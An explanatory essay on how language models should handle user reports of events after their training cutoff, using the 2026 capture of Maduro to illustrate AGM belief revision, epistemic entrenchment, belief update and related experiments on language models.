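# How language models should revise beliefs when users report events after the training cutoff

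## What happens when a user reports an event the model was not trained on

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face criminal charges (Garcia Cano, Toropin and Tucker, *Maduro is now in the U.S. to face criminal charges*, 2026). That morning, OpenAI's ChatGPT denied that this had happened, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026).

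ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, which its developer stops collecting at some date. People then use the model for months or years and tell it about newer events. Some of these reports are true and others are mistakes, jokes or attempts to trick the model, and it can be hard to tell which from the conversation alone. The question is what the model should believe and say when a user reports an event that its training could not have covered.

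### Stored knowledge and context

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. The version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture had a cutoff in September 2024, about fifteen months before the event. Newer models have later cutoffs but face the same problem. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for every current Claude model.

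These dates are less precise than they look. Anthropic gives some models both a date at which the training data stops and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable date is February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The date that outside researchers measure can also differ from the stated one. A model may have read about an event from the months between its two dates and still get it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had training data up to August 2025, yet Anthropic's instructions to Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office that January. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these instructions closely, explained in April 2026 that without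 the reminder the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned so thoroughly that his claim to have won the 2020 election was false.

A model's stored knowledge is what it can say from training alone. This knowledge sits in the weights, the large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* explains that the ability to recite facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights don't change when events happen after training. ChatGPT's belief that Maduro governs Venezuela, for example, was correct when its training data ended. A belief like this, which was true at the cutoff but may have become false since, is a stale belief. Models state stale beliefs in the same tone as current ones.

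Besides what it learned in training, the model has only its context, the text it reads while answering: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any search results. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory, separate from the data the model learned from. To produce each new piece of text, the model runs the context through its fixed weights and computes a probability for every possible continuation. If the user has typed "US forces captured Maduro this morning", that sentence is part of the input for every later word the model writes and can affect all of them, but it doesn't change the weights.

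Telling a model about an event does not teach it in the ordinary sense, because its weights stay the same. In a new conversation the earlier messages are gone, and the model's answers again place Maduro in Caracas. However many users have reported the news, the next one has to report it again. Changing the weights takes further training, such as fine-tuning, which a user cannot do by chatting. The news can even disappear partway through a long chat, since some chat interfaces drop the oldest text once the context window fills up. Memory features help a little. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Release notes* described a memory that works across chats, stored as a list that the user can read, edit and delete. But the list is more text for the model to read, and the knowledge stored in the weights remains out of date.

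The main remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the results to the model's context. Two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR reasonably concluded that the model had not been retrained in that time, so its stored knowledge was still out of date. Searching takes time and computing power, so these products do not search on every query. An automatic routing step decides when to search, by rules the companies do not disclose, and it can skip a search that is needed. Some developers also run models with no search at all. Without a search, the user's report may be the only information the model has about the event.

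### The channels by which a report arrives

A report here is any claim in the context that an event has happened, whoever put it there. Reports arrive in several ways, and the model can check different things about each.

The simplest kind of report is a plain statement, such as "Maduro's been captured." The model can compare it with stored knowledge, judge whether such an event is plausible, and check whether the user's other remarks fit. It cannot tell who the user is, or whether they read the story in a newspaper or made it up to see how the model would respond.

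Users often take an event for granted in a question instead of stating it. A user who asks "Who is running Venezuela now that the Americans have Maduro?" assumes that the capture happened. If it had not, the question would contain a false premise, an untrue claim treated as settled. The model can check the claim in the same ways as before, but it first has to notice that there is a claim to check. If it responds helpfully about vice-presidents and interim governments, it accepts the report without discussing it.

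A pasted article gives the model more to check, including a headline, usually a date and byline, and quotations that may or may not be consistent with one another and with what the model knows of the people quoted. But all of this reached the model through the user, who could have made it up. Nor does detecting a fake prove that the event didn't happen. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the European Broadcasting Union, showed that widely shared pictures of Maduro under armed guard were forgeries. At the time, the White House had confirmed the capture but released no official images of him in custody. A model that correctly identified the pictures as fake and concluded that the capture hadn't happened would have been wrong.

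Search results are better evidence than the user's report, mainly because the user did not write them. Each result has a web address and often a date, and the model can check whether several outlets agree. But it can't see where the outlets got their information, and if they all copied the same mistaken story, their agreement is very weak evidence.

Developers also report events in the system prompt, a block of instructions that they place before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) does this for events after the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May. Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt describes these events, adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and instructs it to confirm them if anyone asks. It also warns that the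 situation may have changed since, and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search.

The model has no independent check on such a notice. The notice appears where the developer's text appears, which is some evidence that the developer wrote it, because a user can imitate the style more easily than the position. Users do try, and the same prompt advises caution about tagged text in the user's messages that claims to come from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives different levels of authority to OpenAI, developers and users, but this ranks their instructions, and a developer's right to tell the model what to do does not make the developer right about who governs Venezuela. If a developer's notice deserves more belief than a stranger's message, it must be because developers have less reason to lie to their own product,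 or more to lose by it.

Finally, the current date affects how the model should judge any reported event, because it shows how much time has passed since the training cutoff. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps supply the date at the start of every conversation, but those prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. There, the model may have no date unless somebody adds one. Anthropic has Opus 5 answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. Such a person would not be astonished to hear that a president had lost power in the meantime. A model with no date may well assume that hardly any time has passed and treat the same news as far less likely.

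### What it means for a model to "believe" something

Here, a model believes a claim in a given conversation if it asserts the claim when the subject comes up, relies on it in further answers, and keeps it under questioning. For example, a model that believes Maduro is in office will name him when asked who Venezuela's president is, use his name in a draft letter to the head of state, and stand by it when the user writes "are you sure?" This discussion doesn't depend on whether language models really have beliefs.

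A model may acknowledge a reported event but continue to rely on its old belief. For example, it may thank the user for the news of Maduro's capture and then, four questions later, include him in a list of sitting presidents. It may also drop a claim because the user repeats an objection more forcefully, without new evidence. Training on text rewards plausible continuations, and a polite acknowledgement is a plausible continuation even if the model's later answers contradict it.

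Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Assertion and Belief*. They gave twelve models sentences in which a speaker states something and also denies believing it, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The models mostly recognized the oddity. With reasoning switched on, they also accepted such a sentence far more readily, by 53 percentage points on average, when the speaker was only reading it off a worksheet. In separate tasks, the models chose what a speaker in a given state of mind could say and inferred a speaker's state of mind from what the speaker said. They attributed the odd sentence to speakers for whom they would never have chosen it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences but not a requirement on speakers. Because the speaker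 in these tests is invented, the results do not show that a model's own assertions are disconnected from whatever it relies on, and philosophers still dispute whether models assert anything. The results are still a decent reason to look at more than the words of a single reply.

### Maduro in symbols

Logicians who study how beliefs should change start with a belief set, called K, which contains everything an agent believes and everything that follows logically from those beliefs. Neither language models nor humans keep such a list, but the idealization makes it easy to see what an agent must give up to accept a new claim. Expansion adds a claim and its consequences to K and removes nothing. Contraction removes a claim without adding anything. Revision adds a claim and removes whatever contradicts it, so that the remaining beliefs are consistent.

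The example that runs through everything below needs three sentences:

- **h**: Maduro holds office in Caracas.
- **c**: US forces have captured him and taken him abroad.
- **r**: if c, then not h.

"Holds office" has to mean that he actually runs the government. If it meant that he is the lawful president, people would disagree about h even without a new event, because Washington did not recognize Maduro as Venezuela's leader before the raid. They would also disagree about r. Garcia Cano and colleagues report that on the day of the capture, Vice President Delcy Rodríguez insisted on state television that Maduro was Venezuela's only president, shortly before the country's high court ordered her to take over as interim president. Rodríguez accepted c and still affirmed Maduro's title, but nobody could have maintained that he was still running the ministries. By October, PBS News called him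 the former president in its headline *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture* (2026).

The model starts with h and r. If c were true, then by r Maduro would not hold office. This contradicts h, so c must be false. Since K includes whatever follows from its members, the model also believes not-c, even if no sentence in its training data denied that US forces had captured him. We can't tell from the outside whether ChatGPT reached its denial in anything like this way, but the denial does follow logically from h and r.

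Now a user reports c. If the model simply adds c to K, K will contain both c and not-c, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. So the model has to remove not-c, and also at least one of h and r, because together they imply not-c. If it gives up h, it ends up believing that US forces have Maduro and that he no longer governs. If it gives up r instead, it ends up believing that he still governs Venezuela while jailed in New York. Nearly everybody would instantly give up h, but consistency alone does not favor that choice, so something else has to explain why r is more worth keeping than h.

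Alternatively, the model can leave K unchanged and reject the report. On 3 January 2026 this meant denying a real event, and CJR worries that such denials may lead people to think the real news had manipulated them. The opposite error is to accept a false report. If a user had typed the same sentence a year earlier, on 3 January 2025, to a model with the same September 2024 cutoff and no search, it would have been false, even though the stored knowledge and the words would have been identical. Any policy based only on those two things gives both users the same answer, so it misleads one of them whether it confirms or denies the capture. Without further evidence, making either error rarer tends to make the other more common.

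Four responses are worth considering. The model can accept the report and give up any beliefs that conflict with it. It can treat the report as news that the world has changed, in which case h was true in September 2024 and there is no mistake to correct. It can assess the source first and estimate how much more probable this message is if US forces have captured Maduro than if they have not. Or it can withhold judgement, neither confirming nor denying the capture until it can check.

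## Accepting the report: the AGM theory of revision

The simplest policy is to believe the user and then revise any beliefs that conflict with the report. The standard theory of how to do this is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, where repealing a provision has no effect if others still imply it. Gärdenfors came to the problem from the logic of conditional sentences. In their theory, an agent that receives a new claim accepts it, keeps its beliefs consistent, and gives up as little as possible.

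### The eight postulates

φ and ψ stand for any two claims. Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows logically from X, so Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths. K+φ is the expansion of K by φ, K÷φ is its contraction by φ, and K∗φ is its revision by φ. ¬, ∧, → and ↔ mean "not", "and", "if … then" and "if and only if", while ∈ means "is in", ∉ "is not in" and ⊆ "is contained in". The postulates follow the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

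| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The revised set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | φ ∈ K∗φ | The agent believes the new claim. |
| Inclusion | K∗φ ⊆ K+φ | The agent gains no beliefs beyond what φ and the old beliefs jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K∗φ = K+φ | If φ does not contradict K, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
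| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ | Only a self-contradictory claim can make the result contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If (φ↔ψ) ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗φ = K∗ψ | Logically equivalent claims have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ)+ψ | Revising by two claims together yields nothing beyond revising by the first and adding the second. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)+ψ ⊆ K∗(φ∧ψ) | If the second claim fits with the result of the first, revising by both together loses nothing either. |

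The last two postulates deal with compound reports. Suppose a user writes that US forces have captured Maduro and that Delcy Rodríguez now runs the government. If the second half is consistent with what the model believes after revising by the first, then revising by the whole sentence gives the same result as revising by the first half and adding the second.

Vacuity covers a lot of news from after the cutoff. If a user mentions a film that came out last month, nothing in K contradicts the claim, so the model adds it and keeps all its old beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) paraphrases the postulate as saying that a claim the agent already believes changes nothing. This is true but covers only a special case, which excludes the film because the model didn't already believe it had come out.

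When a report does contradict K, the postulates constrain revision only weakly. K+c then contains every sentence, so Inclusion rules nothing out, and Vacuity does not apply. An agent could keep only c and its logical consequences, which is called full-meet revision. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, points out that full-meet revision satisfies the AGM postulates despite its implausible results. A model that learned of Maduro's capture and dropped its belief that Paris is the capital of France would violate none of the eight postulates. Ensuring that an agent gives up as little as possible therefore requires more than these postulates.

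### Removing what stands in the way

The Levi identity, which bears the name of the philosopher Isaac Levi, splits revision into two steps:

K∗φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

The agent first contracts K by the negation of the new claim and then adds the claim. In the Maduro example, only the first step involves a choice, because to remove not-c the model has to give up h (Maduro holds office), r (if c, then not h) or both.

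Alchourrón and colleagues handled this choice with partial meet contraction. The agent considers every largest possible part of K that does not imply not-c. If we consider only h and c, there are two such parts: one keeps r and loses h, and the other keeps h and loses r. A selection function picks the best part or parts, and the agent keeps what the chosen parts have in common. If the function picks one part, the model keeps either r or h. If it picks both, the model accepts the capture and has no opinion about whether Maduro still governs. Each of these results satisfies all eight postulates.

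### Entrenchment

To choose among these results, the agent needs a ranking of its beliefs. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed one in 1988 under the name epistemic entrenchment. Write φ ≤ ψ if the agent is at least as unwilling to give up ψ as to give up φ, and φ < ψ if it is strictly more unwilling. The ordering has to meet five conditions, and Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, give the reasoning behind most of them:

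- **Transitivity:** if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- **Dominance:** if φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. The agent cannot give up ψ and keep φ, so it has no way to hold φ more firmly.
- **Conjunctiveness:** φ ≤ (φ∧ψ) or ψ ≤ (φ∧ψ). Giving up "φ and ψ" means giving up at least one of them, so the pair is as firm as its weaker member.
- **Minimality:** if K is consistent, φ is outside K exactly when φ ≤ ψ for every ψ. Claims that the agent does not believe sit at the bottom.
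- **Maximality:** if ψ ≤ φ for every ψ, then φ is a logical truth. Nothing else is completely immune.

The ordering then determines the revision. For any consistent φ, the claim ψ is in K∗φ exactly when (φ→¬ψ) < (φ→ψ). That is, the agent comes to believe ψ if it holds "if φ, then ψ" more firmly than "if φ, then not ψ".

These conditionals are the kind used in logic, which are false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Before any report arrives, K contains both "if c, then h" and "if c, then not h", since both follow from not-c. They don't contradict each other, and together they imply only that US forces have not captured Maduro.

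When the model revises by c, the rule adds not-h exactly when "if c, then h" is less entrenched than r, which is "if c, then not h". The rule keeps r under the same condition, because "if c, then r" is equivalent to r, and "if c, then not r" is equivalent to "if c, then h". So if r is more entrenched than "if c, then h", the model keeps r, drops h and adds not-h. If r is less entrenched, the model keeps h and drops r. If they are equally entrenched, it drops both h and r.

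Adam Grove found an equivalent model, also in 1988. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways the world could be, arranged in nested spheres. The worlds compatible with K are at the center, and the most plausible of the others are closest to them. To revise by φ, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where φ is true, and believes whatever holds in all the φ-worlds in that sphere. A belief is more entrenched when the closest worlds where it is false are further from the center.

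With h and c there are four situations. The numbers below are distances from the center under three possible orderings.

| Situation | Sensible ordering | Bad ordering | Tied ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| In office, not captured (the model's belief) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of office, not captured | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Captured and out of office | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Captured and still governing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **After revising by c** | believes not-h, keeps r | keeps h, believes not-r | no opinion on h or r |

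In the bad ordering, h is *less* entrenched than r, since the nearest situation where h is false is at distance 1 and the nearest where r is false is at distance 2. A model with this ordering would readily believe that Maduro had lost an election. But if it were told that US forces have him, it would conclude that he is running the ministries from his cell. Comparing r with h would not catch this error, so the rule compares r with "if c, then h" instead.

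Such a model's answers could look much like those of a model that thanks the user for the news and then lists Maduro among the sitting presidents. One way to tell a bad ordering from inconsistency is to ask the model whether a prisoner in New York can run a government in Caracas. If it answers no and still lists him, its beliefs are contradictory. If it answers yes, its beliefs are consistent and satisfy AGM, but its ordering of them is absurd.

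### What the theorems do not supply

*Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) explains that every ordering that meets the five conditions yields a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every revision that satisfies the postulates comes from such an ordering. Grove proved the same for spheres. These representation theorems are useful because they turn a list of abstract rules into a procedure, but they establish only that some ordering exists. All three orderings in the table meet the conditions, including the one that yields the belief that Maduro is governing from jail.

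Almeida and Casals list the need for a preference structure among the main obstacles to using AGM in practice, and the theory offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Even when the ordering is known, exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The standard conditions also imply that any two beliefs are comparable, which is a demanding assumption for a language model trained on subjects as unrelated as Venezuelan politics and the price of copper. Lindström and Rabinowicz drop that requirement, but an agent may then have several equally reasonable revisions and no rule for choosing between them.

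### Ranking beliefs by how fast they perish

Gärdenfors originally proposed keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so that laws of nature generally outrank single facts. For a model with a training cutoff, this ordering helps in the Maduro case, because r rests on a general truth about what people can do from a foreign jail and h is a single fact. It helps less in choosing between single facts. "Maduro holds office" and "Hugo Chávez died in March 2013" explain about equally little, but only the first could become false at any time.

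This suggests ranking beliefs by how quickly they go out of date. Prices, officeholders and the latest version of a piece of software would go near the bottom, and past dates and laws of nature near the top. When a report conflicts with a belief near the bottom, a likely explanation is that the world has changed, without anyone having made an error. (AGM has no representation of time and handles the conflict as if K had been mistaken all along.) When a report conflicts with the date of Chávez's death, someone has made an error, and it is probably in the report, because the date is well documented.

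To illustrate the ranking with made-up numbers, suppose that facts of a given kind go out of date at a constant rate, and that officeholders last another five years on average and prices six months. After the fifteen months between ChatGPT's cutoff and the capture, about 78 percent of its beliefs about officeholders would still be true, along with about 8 percent of its beliefs about prices and all of its beliefs about the dates of past events. The day after the cutoff, the three percentages would be almost the same, so a model needs the current date to rank its beliefs this way.

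People who build databases use rankings like this to decide how much to trust old entries. *Chronofy* (2026) multiplies the weight of each fact by exp(−β·Δt), where Δt is the fact's age and β is a decay rate for that type of fact. A blood type has a β of about zero, so it keeps its full weight. The formula sets β at twice the rate at which the underlying quantity drifts back to its average, which suits a blood-pressure reading but suits a presidency less well. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) instead learns how long a fact stays reliable from the record, using how often people measure something and how much it changes between measurements. It treats these separately because something measured constantly may hardly ever change.

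A belief's chance of survival cannot simply serve as its entrenchment, because, as Lindström and Rabinowicz warn, entrenchment and probability obey different axioms. A hundred independent beliefs that are each 99 percent likely are jointly only about 37 percent likely, but by Conjunctiveness their conjunction is as entrenched as the least entrenched of them. One way around this is to rank situations by the most durable belief that would be false in each, with more durable beliefs putting a situation farther away. In "captured and out of office", h and not-c are false, and both describe how things stood at the cutoff. In "captured and still governing", r is false, and r does not go out of date. The first situation is therefore closer, so revising by c sensibly leads to "captured and out of office".

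Ranking claims by how often they appeared in training gives a different answer. News articles have very often called Maduro president since 2013, but hardly anyone has written that a man in a New York jail cannot run Venezuela's ministries. If frequency sets the distances, "captured and still governing" is closer, and the model keeps h and gives up r. Frequency can also rank a stable fact too low. An obscure official's date of birth may appear only once in the training data, but it will never change.

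Frequency still matters, because many independent mentions are good evidence that a claim was true when people wrote it, and a model may have learned the obscure birthday wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes rare facts as the most vulnerable to degradation as models grow. A sensible ordering would depend on both whether the belief was ever true and whether it is likely to still be true. Frequency is mostly evidence about whether it was ever true.

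Ranking beliefs by perishability makes a model easiest to mislead about officeholders, prices and recent events, which are among the things people most often have reason to lie about.

### What ordering language models seem to have

Nobody programs an entrenchment ordering into a language model, but experiments give some idea of which beliefs a model gives up. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work in which an entity's prominence in the training data influenced whether a model followed its context or its stored knowledge. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models were less receptive to context about facts they remembered strongly. Both findings suggest that the frequency ranking has some influence on which beliefs a model keeps.

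The evidence is more mixed on whether perishable facts are easier to update. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that context was less effective at changing models' answers about facts that vary with time or viewpoint than about fixed ones. If that holds generally, retrieval is least effective for the facts where models need it most. However, *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found support for its hypothesis that changeable facts are easier to update.

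Dey and colleagues ran each group's test on the other's data and traced much of the disagreement to how the datasets sort facts. DYNAMICQA estimated changeability from the number of Wikipedia edits, so a film's director could count as a changing fact. MuLan sorted facts by whether the relation itself changes over time. On MuLan's data, changeable facts were easier to shift on both tests. For Llama 2, for instance, a score for how far context moved the answers was 7.1 for changeable facts and 6.0 for fixed ones. On DYNAMICQA's data, the results were mixed.

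MuLan's sorting is much closer to perishability, so its result deserves more weight here. MuLan's prompts begin with "Imagine that", and a model's answer about an imaginary president doesn't show that it would accept a report about a real one. But Dey and colleagues found the same pattern with passages written in the style of Wikipedia, which reduces this concern.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners, and labeled each by whether the answer had changed since the model's cutoff. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while answering, to detect which facts had changed. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the probe scored the changed one higher 80 to 93 percent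 of the time, depending on the model. Existing methods based on whether the model seemed correct, unsure or inconsistent did little better than chance.

The models cannot have read about events after their cutoffs, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was due to change, such as a term of office near its end. The probe's direction in the model's internal space was also almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so a model can be fully confident of an answer while representing it internally as perishable. The experiment does not establish that models use this information when deciding whether to believe a user. But it makes ordering beliefs by perishability look feasible, because models already have much of the information needed.

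### AGM in research on language models

The first explicit use of belief revision for language models was in model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued that editing is belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems, and they listed twelve. One is that a new fact often leaves many possibilities open. For example, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where they live instead. The same problem arises when a model accepts Maduro's capture. Under AGM, it should believe not-h, but its belief about who governs instead depends on which successor its ordering places closest. A model that knew Rodríguez was vice president might reasonably pick her.

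Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences about people, such as where they studied and what jobs they had, and fitted an ideal probabilistic reasoner to the same sentences. They then edited the model's weights to add new facts, gave the reasoner the same facts, and compared the results. The edited model gave the new answer when asked directly, but its related beliefs did not shift as the reasoner's did. The model failed at the part of revision that AGM addresses, although the study tested edits to weights rather than reports in a conversation.

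Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested contraction within a conversation. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer is still B, because B still has the highest score, but accuracy across ten open-weight models fell from 100 percent to 46.7 percent. When the withdrawal changed the answer, accuracy was 93.1 percent. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised accuracy on the unchanged cases from 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent, and telling them to review the remaining evidence helped only a little.

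In AGM terms, the models gave up more beliefs than they had to. In some of their written reasoning, they dropped the candidate from consideration, as if withdrawing "B has priority" meant "B is not eligible". That confuses removing a claim with accepting its opposite. A model that makes this mistake might respond to news that Maduro has lost power by also dropping its belief that his party controls the legislature, even though the news doesn't contradict that belief. The study tested fairly small models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest current ones may do better.

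Aravanis applies AGM to training instead of conversation, modeling how simple networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs learn as a series of AGM revisions and contractions. The correspondence is interesting, but these networks are very different from a chatbot that has just heard some news.

### Is a user's message a claim to accept?

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. Its best defense is that AGM begins after the agent has decided to accept a claim. K∗c is the set of beliefs the agent should hold given c, and whether c is credible is a separate question with its own evidence. Even theories that let the agent refuse a claim tend to keep the two questions separate. In credibility-limited revision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent first decides whether the claim is credible and, if so, revises in the ordinary AGM way. A model can also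 work out K∗c without accepting c, so that it can tell the user, "If that's right, Maduro is no longer in power."

The objection is that a user's message isn't yet an accepted claim. If a model revises its beliefs by whatever users report, the Success postulate makes it believe every report. It would correctly believe a user who reported the capture on 3 January 2026, but it would equally believe a user who typed the same sentence a year earlier, when it was false. Hase and colleagues similarly object that model-editing requests don't indicate their source, even though a public chatbot should sometimes doubt what people tell it.

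A defender of AGM can reply that the model has revised by the wrong sentence. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, observes that revising by a claim adds the claim but not the fact that someone reported it. A chatbot can be sure of the report, because the text is in its context. Let u be the sentence "this user has written that US forces captured Maduro." Success is then harmless when applied to u, and u is consistent with h, r and not-c. Unless the model has a further belief about how reliable users are, Vacuity requires it to add u and keep believing that Maduro is in office.

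Huber gives an example that includes the missing belief. Sophia believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday and, more firmly, that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast is for rain. This is a fact about the forecast, and she gives up her belief in a sunny Wednesday only because she trusts forecasts more. By the same rule, the chatbot should come to believe c exactly when it holds "if this user wrote it, it is true" more firmly than "if this user wrote it, it is false".

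This reply preserves Success, but whether to believe the user now depends entirely on the ordering, which AGM does not provide. Perishability fills only part of that gap. It makes h easy to give up, since presidents often leave office. But the report directly contradicts not-c, and perishability does not make that belief easy to give up, since foreign armies very rarely seize presidents.

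## Treating the report as news that the world has changed

AGM has no representation of time, so it treats the model's stale belief about Maduro as a mistake. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that cases like this need a separate operation, update, which brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* reserves revision for new information about a world that has stayed the same.

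The idea came from work on databases. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (1999), imagine a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in Office 2". Revision treats the old entry as an error, while update treats the new entry as evidence that somebody moved the table.

### Moving each possible world separately

As in Grove's model, revision by φ keeps the most plausible φ-worlds overall. Update instead takes each world compatible with K in turn, finds the φ-worlds that the smallest change would lead to from there, and keeps all of them. If [K] is the set of worlds compatible with K, and min(w, φ) is the set of φ-worlds closest to w, then

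[K⋄φ] = the union of min(w, φ) over every w in [K]

"Closest" means something different in update and revision. Lang explains in *Belief Update Revisited* (2007) that closeness in update depends on how easily one situation can turn into another, while in revision it depends on what the agent finds plausible. Distances in update can also differ by direction, since breaking a vase is easier than restoring it.

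In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and it orders a robot to put the book on the floor. "The book is on the floor" is consistent with what the agent already believes, so under AGM's Vacuity postulate the agent adds it and keeps everything else. The agent then concludes that the magazine is not on the floor, which is odd, because the robot never touched the magazine. Under update, the agent considers the two possible worlds separately. If the book was already on the floor, nothing changes. If the magazine was on the floor, both are there now. The agent therefore believes that the book is on the floor and has no opinion about whether the magazine is.

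The same thing can happen after a training cutoff. Suppose a model knows that exactly one of two bills, A and B, was law at its cutoff, but not which one. A user says, "A is law now." Under revision, the model concludes that B is not law. Under update, it allows for the possibility that B was law at the cutoff and that A has passed since, so it draws no conclusion about whether B is law.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares the two sets of postulates line by line. Closure, Success, Extensionality and Superexpansion carry over to update unchanged, and Inclusion follows from the others. The main differences are these:

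| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| φ does not contradict K | Vacuity: the agent adds φ and gives up nothing. | U2: if K already contains φ, nothing changes. The rule does not cover a φ that K leaves open. |
| Compound claims | Subexpansion applies to every K. | Weaker rules (U6 and U7) replace it. A stronger version of update keeps Subexpansion, but only where K settles every question. |
| K is contradictory | Revising by a consistent claim restores consistency. | K stays contradictory. |
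| K leaves several possibilities open | No corresponding rule | U8: the agent updates each possibility separately and combines the results. |

U8 keeps B open in the example of the bills. Researchers disagree about some of the other rules. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, examined ten update operations and found that most of them violated most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. Lang considers both U8 and Success uncontroversial. Because of Success, an agent that updates believes whatever the user reports, just as an agent that revises does.

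### Why update suits a training cutoff

A report about January 2026 gives the model no reason to doubt training data that ended in September 2024, including newspapers that called Maduro president. Under update, the model keeps the belief that Maduro held office at the cutoff and drops only the belief that he holds office now. It can still say who signed a Venezuelan decree in 2023.

Treating the report as an update also changes what the model has to weigh against it. The news articles in the training data describe the world up to September 2024, so they are evidence against a capture in January 2026 only if things have stayed the same since then, which the articles were not written to show. If the model instead treats the report as contradicting the training data, it has to weigh one stranger's claim against thousands of articles, and it will usually reject the claim.

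Update is less helpful in deciding what else to believe once the model accepts the capture. The model starts with a single possibility about whether Maduro is in office and whether US forces have him, so update has only one world to change. Bonanno agrees with earlier work by Peppas and colleagues that revising and updating are much the same for a fixed set of beliefs. The model still needs a measure of distance between worlds, and a simple one can go wrong. Lang describes an operator, due to Marianne Winslett, that makes the new claim true and changes no more facts than necessary. Starting from "in office, not captured", the operator has US forces capture Maduro but leaves him governing. It avoids this only if the rule that captives don't govern is fixed in advance.

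Many experiments on belief change ask models to accept implausible changes that never happened. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, criticize tests that use edits such as moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which conflicts with what a model knows about British football. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on such edits to well-documented facts, it correctly answered only 17.86 percent of questions about related facts. They instead invented events for 2030 to 2035, including a World Cup and a typhoon, that fit what models already know.

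Even so, Llama-3.1-8B did badly when retrieval methods placed the invented facts in its context. It averaged 17.09 percent, mostly because it declined to answer 72.53 percent of the time, even when it had the relevant facts. This is a small model from 2024, and the two scores come from different methods, so they are weak evidence about which kind of change is easier. But they suggest that avoiding a contradiction is not enough if a model has learned to decline questions about the future.

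### Reports that correct the past

Some news that comes out after the cutoff is about how things were before it. Suppose a journal retracts a 2023 drug trial because the researchers made up the data, and a user tells the model that the drug does not work. The drug never worked, but a model that treats the report as news of a change will conclude that the drug has stopped working, and will keep its false belief that the drug worked in 2023.

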